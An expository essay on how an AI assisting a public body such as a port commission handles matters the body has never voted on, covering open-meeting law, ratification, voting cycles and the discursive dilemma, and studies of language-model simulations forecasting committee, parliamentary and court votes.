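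An AI could also break the rule by accident. If all five commissioners use one assistant with a shared memory, one might tell it that the fire plan looks thin, and it might then mention this to another as a concern on the commission. The assistant therefore needs to keep each commissioner's conversations separate, even if nobody intends to hold a vote by email.

Federal law allows one-by-one voting much more freely. The owner of a Missouri radio station objected that the FCC had rejected its request by notation vote, arguing that such votes would let agencies escape the Sunshine Act by never meeting. MacKinnon (1978), in *Communications Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, rejected the argument for the D.C. Circuit. The Act covers business that members conduct jointly, and the committee that settled its final text had written that members could still consider items "circulated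 to them sequentially in writing". The judge added that requiring a meeting on every trivial item would slow agencies "perhaps to a standstill".

An AI could therefore circulate vote sheets for the FCC and count the results, as a secretary does, but sending the same messages to a California city council would probably be unlawful. However, the federal cases don't strongly support settling new policy by vote sheet. MacKinnon mentioned a commentary that warned against excessive use of notation votes, and found nothing to suggest that the radio case deserved more attention than it got. A later appeals decision, *McChesney v. FEC* (2018), also concerned a routine matter, according to ACUS. If an AI carried arguments back and forth until three commissioners agreed, the process would also look more like joint deliberation than individual voting.

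The federal remedies are also weak. No court has ever reversed an agency's action for breaking the Sunshine Act. The public may not find out what an agency decided by notation vote, so ACUS recommended in 2014 that agencies publish short summaries of those decisions.

### Approving an act afterwards

If nobody asks the body in time, it may still be able to ratify the act, which means voting later to adopt something done for it without authority. Under the Restatement of Agency, a ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

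Only a principal with the power to do the act can ratify it. For the port, this means the commission, voting under its own rules. The commissioners must know the material facts, or knowingly take the risk of not knowing them. They must also ratify before any deadline that fixes someone else's rights, and before circumstances change so much that it would be unfair to hold the other party to the deal.

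The Supreme Court applied the rule on deadlines in *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). The D.C. Circuit had ruled against the FEC, holding that the commission's makeup was unconstitutional because two officers of Congress sat on it as non-voting members. Within the 90 days allowed, the FEC asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it needed permission from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there. The Solicitor General gave permission on May 26, 1994, about four months after the January 20 deadline. The Court held that this was too late and dismissed the case, reasoning that the Solicitor General could otherwise in effect extend a deadline that Congress had set.

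The FEC was more successful in its other lawsuits. It had sued Legi-Tech, a company that sold information about campaign donors, while the two officers still sat on the commission. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the six voting members reconstituted the commission without them and voted again to pursue the case. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the D.C. Circuit accepted this as a ratification. When the commission voted again, the lawsuit was still pending and the commission had the power to bring it.

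The judges in *Legi-Tech* recognised that the second vote might have been a rubber stamp. They declined to examine how seriously the commissioners had reconsidered, and thought that starting over would almost certainly produce the same result. Another appeals court was somewhat stricter in *Advanced Disposal Services East v. NLRB* (2016), requiring the ratifier to know fully what it was approving and to make a "detached and considered" decision.

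That standard is awkward for software that acts in bulk. Suppose the port's AI issues 250 permits in a month, and the commissioners approve them all as one line on a consent agenda. If the list gives only the crewless ship's name and length, the commissioners arguably haven't ratified its permit, because they didn't know that nobody was aboard. The AI would have to single out that permit and explain what was new about it.

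### Why a later vote is a weak safeguard

Even if the commissioners are fully informed when they vote afterwards, they face a different decision from the one they would have made on Monday. With the ship at the berth and its cargo half unloaded, they are deciding whether to make it leave rather than whether to admit it.

Suppose a commissioner values the visit at *v*, which is negative for someone opposed to it, and values undoing it at −*r*. The commissioner would vote to admit the ship if *v* is above zero but, once it has arrived, would vote to let it stay if *v* is above −*r*. If the five commissioners' values are 3, 1, −1, −2 and −6, and *r* is 4, the commission would have refused the ship by three votes to two on Monday but would let it stay by four to one on Friday, even though no commissioner's view of crewless ships has changed.

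Similar reasoning underlies the senators' complaint that a later FCC vote on the Nexstar merger would be a formality. Once an act can't be undone, *r* is in effect infinite, and a later vote can only settle the paperwork and any liability.

Some commissioners will also vote to ratify out of fairness to the shipowner. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that people who deal with the government bear the risk that its agent lacked authority, so a refusal to ratify may leave an owner who did nothing wrong with an invalid permit.

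Ratification works better for steps that are easy to undo. If its delegation lets it manage the berth calendar, the AI could pencil the ship in until the commissioners vote, and release the slot if they refuse. The port could also adopt a rule that any act beyond the AI's authority lapses unless the commission ratifies it at its next meeting. The act would then lapse on a tie, whereas under the SEC's duty officer rule it stands.

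### Four days at the port

Suppose the crewless ship is due at noon on Friday, and the port has Seattle's rules on notice and voting. Most of the written procedures would be too slow, even where the law allows them. The deadline for an NRC-style vote that began on Monday would fall ten days after the ship was due. A 72-hour silence procedure would just fit, but a commissioner who didn't reply because of travel would be counted as voting yes. A special meeting could be held with time to spare.

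- **Monday, 9:00.** The request arrives. The AI finds that no vote covers it and holds the permit. It tells the owner that the commissioners have to decide, and asks for a fire plan and for what happens if the ship loses its link to shore.
- **Monday, 9:15.** The executive director, the harbour master and the port's lawyer receive the AI's reasons for referring the request, with the arrival time at the top.
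- **Monday, 1:00 p.m.** The harbour master replies that a shore crew could handle the lines and that a tug with fire pumps is free on Friday.
- **Monday, 3:00 p.m.** The president calls a special meeting for Wednesday at 10:00. The AI drafts the notice and a motion, and the clerk checks and posts them by 4:00, which gives 42 hours' notice.
- **Tuesday.** Commissioners send questions. The AI answers from the file and adds each factual answer to the public papers, without saying who asked. When one commissioner asks how the others are leaning, it declines to say. The owner's fire plan arrives at 5:00 p.m.
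- **Wednesday, 10:00.** Four commissioners attend. The motion to admit the ship has two supporters. A third says the fuel barge is too close, and moves an amendment to use a different berth and keep the tug alongside. The amended motion passes 3–1 at 11:20.
- **Wednesday, 11:45.** The berth manager signs a permit with those conditions, 48 hours before the ship is due.

If only two commissioners had turned up on Wednesday, the clerk could have posted a new notice by 11:00 for a meeting at the same time on Thursday. The owner would still have had 25 hours' warning of a refusal. If the second meeting had also failed, the ship would have had to go elsewhere.

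Wednesday's result would also have been hard to get from a quick poll, because the version that passed did not exist until the commissioners met. If they had been asked by email on Monday whether to admit the ship, the third commissioner would have said no, leaving two in favour.

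## Does a body have a view on a matter it has never considered?

If the port's AI had forecast the majority's view on Monday, it would have been predicting what five commissioners wanted before any of them had thought about crewless ships. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave a well-known reason to doubt that such a view exists. His article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) concerned legislative intent, which judges often look for when a statute is vague about the case before them. Shepsle called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Lupia and McCubbins, *Lost in Translation*, 2005). A legislature has many members with different aims, and majority voting doesn't always combine those aims into one.

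Many legal scholars reach a similar view through different arguments. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that several rival schools assume that a complex body with many members has no actual intention on the difficult issues that reach courts. Matters a board has never voted on are often difficult in the same way.

### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose the five commissioners can grant the crewless ship's permit outright, grant it with conditions such as a tug standing by, or refuse it. Two commissioners want the trade and rank the options, from best to worst, as grant, conditions, refuse. Two care most about fire and rank them conditions, refuse, grant. The fifth dislikes crewless ships but thinks special conditions would invite more of them, so ranks the options refuse, grant, conditions.

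Each ranking makes sense by itself. But a majority prefers granting to conditions by 3–2, conditions to refusal by 4–1, and refusal to granting by 3–2. The commission's preferences go round in a circle, which voting theorists call a cycle. If the commissioners compare two options and then put the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
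| Grant beats conditions, 3–2 | Refusal beats grant, 3–2 | Refuse |
| Conditions beat refusal, 4–1 | Grant beats conditions, 3–2 | Grant |
| Refusal beats grant, 3–2 | Conditions beat refusal, 4–1 | Grant with conditions |

Whichever option enters last wins. Even with all five rankings, a forecaster couldn't predict the commission's choice without the order of the votes.

Even knowing the order of the votes may not be enough to predict the outcome. Boards usually settle a motion's wording before voting on whether to pass it. This is the order in the first row of the table, and it leads to refusal. But the two commissioners who want the trade may see that an unconditional permit will lose the final vote. If they support the conditions in the first vote, the amended motion passes 4–1. So the forecaster also has to predict whether members will vote tactically, which depends on what they know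 about one another.

Shepsle relied partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem concerns how to turn individual preferences into one group ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls "a very basic question" of collective decision-making.

Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible combination of preferences. Lupia and McCubbins object that the proof needs only one troublesome combination for each rule and does not show how common such combinations are.

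Each member of a five-person board can rank three options in six ways, which gives 7,776 combinations for the whole board. Of these, 540 produce a cycle in the majority's preferences, a rate of about 7% if every ranking is equally likely. Real members' rankings aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower, and adding options creates more ways for a cycle to form.

### How far an agenda can lead

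Permit conditions often vary in more than one way, such as the fee and the distance from the fuel barge. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a series of majority votes on such choices can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. Each proposal beats the one before it, though no member changes their mind. The series can end at a proposal that every member likes less than some alternative.

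A fourth option at the port shows how this can happen. Suppose the conditions require one tug, and someone proposes a version with two. All five commissioners think the second tug is a waste, so each ranks the two-tug permit just below the one-tug permit. The commission starts with the one-tug permit. Granting without conditions beats it 3–2, refusal beats granting without conditions 3–2, and the two-tug permit beats refusal 4–1. After three majority votes, the commission has a permit that all five commissioners think is worse than the one it started with.

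A chair with legal control of the agenda would still find this hard in practice. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions. The chair must know every member's preferences, members must not vote tactically, and the number of proposals must be unlimited. The rules must also not require the status quo to be voted on last, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally does.

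If it does come last, the winner must be either the existing situation or an option that beats it. At the port, this rules out an unconditional permit, which loses to refusal 3–2. It doesn't rule out the wasteful two-tug permit, which a president could offer on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and carry 4–1. A commissioner with the right to amend could presumably remove the second tug by 5–0, so a forecast also depends on who may offer amendments.

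Feld and colleagues also show that majority voting tends to pull results towards the centre of the members' preferences. They measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line on a map of possible policies. A median line has no more than half of the members' favourite points on either side. When the yolk is small, moving the result far from the centre takes a very long agenda or very large swings between proposals. A forecaster might therefore predict roughly where a decision will fall even if no single option beats all the others.

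### When the members line up

Cycles can't occur when an odd number of members have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member likes them less the further they lie in either direction from that member's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median member's favourite then beats every other option, a result called the median voter theorem. Vlek notes in *Duncan Black* that Black assumed a vote between every pair of motions.

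The port commission's options run naturally from granting, through granting with conditions, to refusing. Four commissioners' rankings fit that order, but the fifth ranks conditions, the middle option, last. If the fifth instead ranked refusal first, conditions second and granting last, conditions would beat granting 3–2 and refusal 4–1, and would win whatever order the votes were taken in.

The difference would be hard to find in the minutes. A commissioner whose first choice is refusal votes no on both an unconditional permit and a conditional one, whatever their second choice is. Only a vote between the two kinds of permit, such as a vote on an amendment, would reveal that second choice. A forecaster that has learned from final votes could therefore predict every one of them correctly and still be unable to detect whether the commission has a cycle.

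Scholars disagree about how often majority preferences cycle in real bodies. According to Tan's *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (2024), the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey argued that votes in the US Congress fit a single scale from liberal to conservative well enough to avoid cycles. Grofman likewise argues that stable majority outcomes should be common and are what people observe. But Ingham (2013) finds neither good theory nor solid evidence that deliberation prevents cycles. Stable outcomes are also weak evidence of stable preferences, because a board that votes once on one motion won't reveal a cycle. On a port commission that has to weigh trade, fire risk and local jobs, members' views may not fit a single scale.

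Procedure can keep a group's decisions stable even when its members' preferences would not. In a debate that Lupia and McCubbins describe, Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued that rules on committees and amendments keep results stable by limiting the options that reach a vote. William Riker replied that groups also choose their rules, and that losers will try to change them. Lupia and McCubbins add that time and effort are scarce, so members often leave a decision alone even when a majority could overturn it.

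The ship's arrival on Friday would have much the same effect at the port, because the commissioners would have no time to keep voting. But the deadline would stop the cycle wherever it was, so the order of the first votes would matter more.

A higher voting threshold can also prevent cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found assumptions under which no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite outcome if a change needs a 64% majority. Their result suits large electorates better than a board of five, but the port's cycle also breaks if replacing one option with another takes four votes. If the board starts from refusal, conditions beat refusal 4–1, and nothing can then replace them because granting gets only three votes when paired with conditions.

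### A permit that passes in parts and fails as a whole

Removing the third option doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the commission's rules allow a permit only if the ship is safe and the berth is suitable, and the commissioners judge these conditions as follows:

| Commissioners | Is the ship safe? | Is the berth suitable? | Issue the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
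| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 4–1 |

A forecaster that predicts the vote on each condition will conclude that the permit should be issued, while one that predicts the vote on the permit itself will conclude that it should not, even if both predict every commissioner's views correctly.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract was valid and a different majority can find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while most judges find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit proved that no method, including majority voting, can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every rational combination of individual views, gives members equal weight and treats every question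 the same way.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one person settle conflicts, which sacrifices equality. It can require a large majority for every judgment, which leaves some questions unanswered. Or it can give some questions priority, for instance by voting on the conditions and accepting whatever follows from them. List and Pettit warn that members may not agree on which questions should have priority.

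The dilemma can also build up over months. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. An AI reading old minutes could easily miss this problem. If the port commission found in March that a type of crewless ship was safe, and in June that a berth was suitable for it, approval of the permit might seem to follow. But different commissioners may have made up the two majorities, and four of the five might vote against the permit.

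A body's members can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Levmore, in *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities*, observes that many appeals courts require a majority for the outcome of a case but not for the reasoning. If three commissioners vote to admit a ship, each for a different reason, the ship gets its permit, but an AI that applies one of those reasons to the next ship may be following only one commissioner.

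### How New Hampshire's zoning boards vote

Local boards in New Hampshire face this choice when they consider variances, which permit departures from zoning rules. A variance must meet five criteria, including that it isn't contrary to the public interest and doesn't lower the value of surrounding properties. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that some towns vote on each criterion and others don't.

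In 2017 state legislators tried to impose a single voting method. As introduced, the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to voting on variances* (2017) would have allowed a variance only if three members voted yes on all five criteria. The version that both houses adopted required at least three yes votes on each criterion. Suppose each of a board's five members rejects a different criterion. The variance meets the adopted test because every criterion passes 4–1, but it fails the original test, on its natural reading, because no member accepts all five.

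Governor Chris Sununu vetoed the bill, and an override attempt failed. He cited local control and the convenience of a single vote, according to NH Business Review's *Sununu's first veto upholds zoning board procedures*. Estate agents had complained that a project needing several variances could require 15 or 25 votes.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Powers of Zoning Board of Adjustment* now lets each board choose between two voting methods, but the board must use the same one for all applications until it formally votes to change. A change takes effect only after 60 days and can't apply to applications already pending. This stops a board from choosing a method after seeing which result it would give, though it doesn't make either method the correct one.

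The wording of a motion also matters. The state's *ZBA Handbook* (2024) advises boards that an application is not automatically denied when a motion to approve it fails, and that a member should then move to disapprove it. Any action needs three votes, so if four members attend and split evenly, both motions fail. The answer is then no to both "Would the board approve this?" and "Would the board refuse it?"

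### When there is something to forecast

Predicting how a board's majority would vote requires only facts about how individual members would vote, so the board doesn't need a mind of its own. This is compatible with *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025), which argues that legislatures aren't complex enough to hold mental states as groups. Tan defends a similar idea of legislative intent, based on what enough individual members intend.

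On a new matter, however, the members may have no views to add up. Tan argues that legislators can hold intentions about details they haven't studied by relying on their party's experts. Port commissioners might rely on the harbour master in the same way, but then their votes depend on what the harbour master tells them. A commissioner who hears only about the cargo may vote differently from one who has also read the fire plan. Anyone forecasting the vote therefore has to state what information they assume the members have.

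A narrow question can have a definite answer even if nobody knows it yet, such as whether these five commissioners, after reading the fire plan, would pass a particular motion at Wednesday's meeting without amending it. Because the question specifies the members, the information, the wording and the procedure, the forecaster doesn't determine the answer by choosing those details, though it may still get the answer wrong.

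The question "What would the commission do about the crewless ship?" leaves all of that open. It has a definite answer only if the reasonable ways of asking it lead to the same result. If there are several options, one has to beat each of the others head to head, and the commission's procedure has to allow a vote on that option. If the decision depends on separate conditions, voting on them separately also has to give the same result as voting on the decision as a whole.

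A forecaster can check for this by predicting the vote between every pair of options. Three options need three predictions. If the port could choose between two berths and require no tugs, one or two, there would be seven options including refusal, and 21 pairs. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* takes the motions as given, which avoids the question of where options come from. An AI can't take the options as given so easily, because commissioners may invent a new one during the meeting, as they did on Wednesday when they moved the ship to another berth.

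If the predictions form a cycle, or the predicted votes on the conditions conflict with the predicted vote on the permit, the AI should report that the result depends on the procedure. The commission's rules may specify that procedure. For example, if they put refusal last in the voting order and the commissioners have the rankings in the first example, the AI can rule out an unconditional permit, but it can't tell whether the result would be refusal or a conditional permit without predicting whether two commissioners will vote tactically. If the rules don't set the order or the method, the commissioners have to do so before anyone can forecast the result.

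## How well can machines forecast a body's votes?

The most detailed attempts to forecast a body's votes concern the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target. Few bodies are better suited to forecasting, because the committee has decades of recorded votes, its members give frequent speeches, and it votes on almost the same question at every meeting, whether to raise, cut or hold the rate. A port commission facing its first crewless ship would probably be harder to forecast.

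### A simulated interest-rate committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the committee with twelve copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Each copy plays one voting member and works from a persona, a written description of that member's career, past leanings, typical concerns and speeches, with the most recent speeches counting most. All twelve receive the economic data available at the time, along with news, regional reports and the committee's last statement. A simulated meeting then runs as follows:

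1. Each member privately recommends a rate and states how confident they are.
2. The chair describes the main problem facing the committee without revealing a preferred rate.
3. In the first round of discussion, members give their reading of the economy, with junior members going first. Nobody names a rate, but listeners adjust their views after each statement.
4. In the second round, each member names the rate they now favour.
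5. The chair proposes a single rate. Members signal support, discomfort or dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal.
6. The members vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

The program represents each member's view as a bell curve around their preferred rate. The curve's width in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) is 25 × (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is the member's confidence. The width is about 6 basis points for a member who is 80% confident and 25 for one who is 50% confident, so the same argument moves the less confident member further.

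Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members dissent about as often as real ones, in roughly 4% to 8% of votes. The realistic rate of dissent is therefore not evidence that the simulation works.

### The test on 218 meetings

The main test covers every meeting from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each one, the researchers gave the simulation the actual rate, statement and membership from the previous meeting. They compared its forecasts with those of three simpler methods, including the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate based on inflation and the state of the economy.

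| Method | Average error (basis points) | Right direction | Average error at the 74 meetings where the rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated meeting | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, counted mechanically | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| Assume no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

The simulation correctly classified 39 of 40 rises, 29 of 34 cuts and 130 of 144 decisions to hold. It did worst when the committee did something unusual. Nine of its twelve errors above 25 basis points came at meetings where the Federal Reserve moved the rate by half a point or more. In March 2020, the committee made an emergency cut of one point, and the simulation predicted a cut of about a third of a point. In 2022, the committee raised the rate by three-quarters of a point four times in a row, and the simulation predicted a rise of less than 40 basis points each time.

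Starting from the actual previous rate also helps a great deal. The committee changed the rate by 25 basis points or less at 88% of the meetings, so a forecast of no change would have been within 25 basis points at those meetings. The simulation was that close at 94.5% of them. An earlier draft found much lower accuracy when the simulation started from its own previous forecasts instead, according to Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a presentation at the European Central Bank. A matter the body has never voted on lacks this advantage because there is no previous decision to start from.

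### Forecasting or remembering?

GPT-4o's training data describes many of these decisions. When the researchers asked the model for the decisions without giving it any economic data, it was correct for 97.2% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation didn't draw on this memory. The simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 meetings afterwards. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could state when asked.

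This is reasonable evidence against simple recall, but the later meetings were easy to forecast. The Federal Reserve cut the rate at six of the 22, by 175 basis points in total. Forecasting no change every time would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points, slightly better than the simulation's 9.1, partly because the simulation doesn't round its forecasts to quarter points. On direction, the simulation was right at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 onwards, and "no change" would have been right at 17. Recent meetings therefore give little sign that the simulation does better than always guessing "no change".

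Forecasts made in advance avoid the problem of memory. On April 10, 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the rest of the year's meetings, including a cut in April and a rise in June. The committee held the rate both times. A corrected version of the program gets both decisions right, but the researchers ran it after they knew the results. They planned a much better test starting in July 2026, filing each forecast in the week before the meeting alongside the odds from prediction markets.

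Newer language models might do better than GPT-4o, but their training data covers more of the meetings, which leaves fewer meetings outside that data to test them on.

### Does simulated discussion help?

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested what discussion adds by feeding the members' private opinions into a mathematical voting model, which they ran 10,000 times for each meeting. The voting model was slightly more accurate overall than the simulated discussion, with an average error of 7.5 basis points against 8.3. Removing the discussion from the simulation also improved accuracy a little. In the earlier draft that Holm-Hadulla reviewed, the simulated discussion outperformed the voting model by 29%, so this comparison seems to depend on details of the program.

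Discussion did change the level of agreement. Dissent rose by about 40% when the researchers removed either the first round or the chair's opening. The voting rule made little difference to accuracy, with an average error between 8.2 and 8.7 basis points under median, supermajority and unanimity rules. Members who largely agree will reach much the same result under any of these rules, but a divided board may not.

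Counting predicted opinions takes little work, and these results suggest that it may be good enough for a choice like an interest rate, where the options can be ordered from low to high. Holm-Hadulla points out that central banks also decide how to describe their plans, and that the combined choice of rate and description may have no clear median.

Independent evidence supports giving each member a separate persona. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) studied more than forty years of the real committee's forecasts and arguments. They found that members hold distinct and persistent beliefs about how the economy works, and so read the same data differently. The committee also leans towards members whose beliefs fit recent data better, and an equal-weight count would not reflect this.

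### Pressure on the chair and on the members

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation for experiments that nobody could run on the real committee. In one, the US president demanded a rate of 2.625% at the July 2026 meeting, one percentage point below the existing rate. The researchers first applied the pressure to the chair in private, moving the chair's proposal part or all of the way towards the demand. The other members voted the proposal down. Even when the chair proposed the 2.625% the president wanted, the committee settled on 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without the pressure.

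Public pressure worked better than private pressure. When every member knew about the president's campaign, the final rate was about 10 basis points lower, a tenth of the cut the president had demanded. A public demand for a one-point rise pushed the rate up by about 10 basis points. The campaign gave members no new economic information, so a forecast of their votes could become outdated even if the economic facts stayed the same.

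The failure of private pressure depends on a rule the researchers wrote into the program, under which the committee adopts the median member's rate if the chair's proposal fails. On many boards, a failed motion leaves things as they are. Under that rule, the rate would have stayed at 3.625%, almost 20 basis points below what the simulated members wanted. A chair acting for the president could have blocked the rise by proposing something the others would reject.

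### Changing the members

Another experiment changed who sat on the committee but kept the economic data the same, with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation over four meetings. With the real members, the simulated rate ended 2026 at 2.96%. Replacing four of the twelve with past members known as hawks, who tend to favour higher rates, gave 4.06%. Replacing four with doves, who tend to favour lower rates, gave 2.38%.

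The study's headline figure of 168 basis points is the gap between the two altered committees. Compared with the real committee, the hawks raised the rate by 110 basis points and the doves lowered it by 58.

Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that membership matters far more than who is chair, since changing the chair moved the rate by only about 2 basis points. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 168 basis points built up over four meetings, each starting from the rate simulated at the previous one, while they measured the chair's effect one meeting at a time. At the first meeting, the four hawks wanted a rate 37 basis points higher on average than the four doves did. Even that gap is reason enough for a port to rebuild its forecaster after an election changes the commission.

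### FedSight AI

Researchers have built several simulations of the same committee, including the one in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025). *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest scores. Its best version correctly predicted the outcomes of 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). Predicting no change every time would have been right for nine of them.

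FedSight AI simulates three members instead of twelve, and they represent types of policymaker, such as "Regional Pragmatists", rather than real people. One program drafts three policy options, and the members discuss them and vote. The system can therefore forecast the outcome but not any real member's vote.

It also receives the odds of a rate change implied by financial markets two days before the meeting, and a chart of where policymakers expect rates to go. Much of its accuracy may come from these inputs, and no market gives odds on what a port commission will do about a crewless ship. Hou and colleagues mainly compare their system with other forecasting models, not with the market odds alone. Like *FOMC In Silico*, it uses GPT-4o, and six of its 16 test meetings took place before that model's training data ended.

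### Legislators and judges

Legislatures vote on a much wider range of subjects. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 important proposals from 2024. The prompt gave each member's name, age, birthplace, country, national party and political group, as well as anonymised speeches from the debate. The main model was a version of Llama 3 whose training data ended before the first of these votes.

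The researchers scored predictions of 27,770 individual votes with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model identifies each type of vote. The best version scored 0.793. About 77% of the actual votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would have scored 0.666. The model did best on centre-left and progressive groups and worst on those at the edges of the political spectrum, and it almost never predicted an abstention. It correctly predicted a political group's majority position 86% of the time.

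Most of this accuracy seems to come from knowing who the members are, and their national party was the most useful fact. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 for the version of the model that answered without reasoning first. Port commissioners may not belong to parties, and if they do, party membership may be little help in predicting their votes on fire safety beside a fuel barge.

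The models were also biased. Without a persona, the main model supported 43 of the 47 proposals. A forecaster with a similar bias might overstate a cautious commissioner's support for new proposals.

*DRAssist* (2025) describes a method by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted 83% of individual US Supreme Court votes without using the content of the cases. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case and all nine justices' earlier votes. Colleagues' votes on the same matter would rarely be available when a body has not voted on it, but a similar method might help when four commissioners have made up their minds and the fifth cannot be reached. Unanimous cases are probably the easiest to predict, so accuracy when the four are split two-two could be well below 83%.

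Forecasting before anyone has voted is harder. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes one such task. A model receives the facts of a case and a yes-or-no legal question, and must predict one justice's answer. In some versions it also gets a profile of the justice covering 14 tendencies in legal reasoning, drawn only from opinions written before the case. Researchers could build similar profiles of commissioners from their earlier votes and remarks.

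### Virtual democracy

The idea of predicting each person's vote and then counting the predictions is called virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out a version with four steps:

1. Ask each voter to choose between pairs of options, each described by a list of features.
2. Use those choices to learn how much weight each voter gives to each feature.
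3. Average the voters' weights into a single model.
4. When a new case arrives, score every option with that model and choose the highest.

In their version, voter *i* has a list of weights *βᵢ*. An option with features *x* gets the score *βᵢ · x*, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is Φ(*βᵢ · (x − z)*), where Φ is a standard statistical function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. The researchers proved that, within the averaged model, the option with the highest score wins or ties under most common voting rules, so the system doesn't have to choose between those rules.

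Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on data from Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people had made some 14 choices each. With two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a fuller count of the learned preferences 98.2% of the time. Both results are predictions, and the researchers had no way to check them against what all 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

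A later project, WeBuildAI (2018), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, is closer to a board's situation. It helped a food charity in Pittsburgh decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 practice questions. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices between two options.

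A board should probably skip the averaging step, which is meant to speed up decisions when there are millions of voters. If three commissioners score a permit 1 and two score it −4, the average is −1, and the system refuses a permit that would have passed 3–2. With five voters, software can easily predict each vote and count them.

New features are a more serious problem. Suppose the port's software learns weights for a ship's length, cargo and insurance from past permits. Every earlier ship had a crew, so a weight of zero on "nobody aboard" fits the old votes just as well as a large positive or negative one. Practice questions about crewless ships would solve this, but somebody would have to put them to the commissioners.

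### Language models and artificial delegates

A language model can at least guess how someone's earlier opinions might apply to an unfamiliar subject. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 that came from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained several language models further on some of these choices and had them predict the rest.

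The models predicted individual choices better than the assumption that people always prefer the policies of the candidate closest to their own politics. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. Errors in predicting individuals can partly cancel out in a large group, but much less so on a board of five.

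*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that votes for people who miss a meeting. In a simulation of 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row, each absent voter had a delegate that learned from that voter's own past choices. The delegates mostly restored the balance of influence that full attendance would have produced, until voters were absent more than half the time.

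However, these voters were computer programs with fixed preferences over five features, and the delegates used almost the same formula to learn those preferences. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds in response to new information and one another.

### Equal accuracy, different results

A model that predicts individual votes well can still misrepresent the group's views. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, studied 14 online consultations in which most participants had voted on only some of the proposals. They used several types of model to fill in the missing votes and checked how this affected the overall results. In their illustration, a model predicts 75% of the test votes correctly, yet a proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%.

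Across the real consultations, accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in how believable the approval rates were. The most accurate model overall ranked fifth for believability. The researchers also measured how far each model misjudged approval within particular groups, such as people with similar politics. For the group with the largest error on each proposal, even the best model was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

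One of their measures may be too strict. It checks whether a proposal's approval rate, after the model has filled in the missing votes, falls within the range estimated from the real votes. That range assumes that the people who voted were a random sample, so the measure could penalise a model that correctly adjusts for who didn't vote. The errors for particular groups don't depend on that assumption in the same way, because the researchers checked them against real votes hidden from the models.

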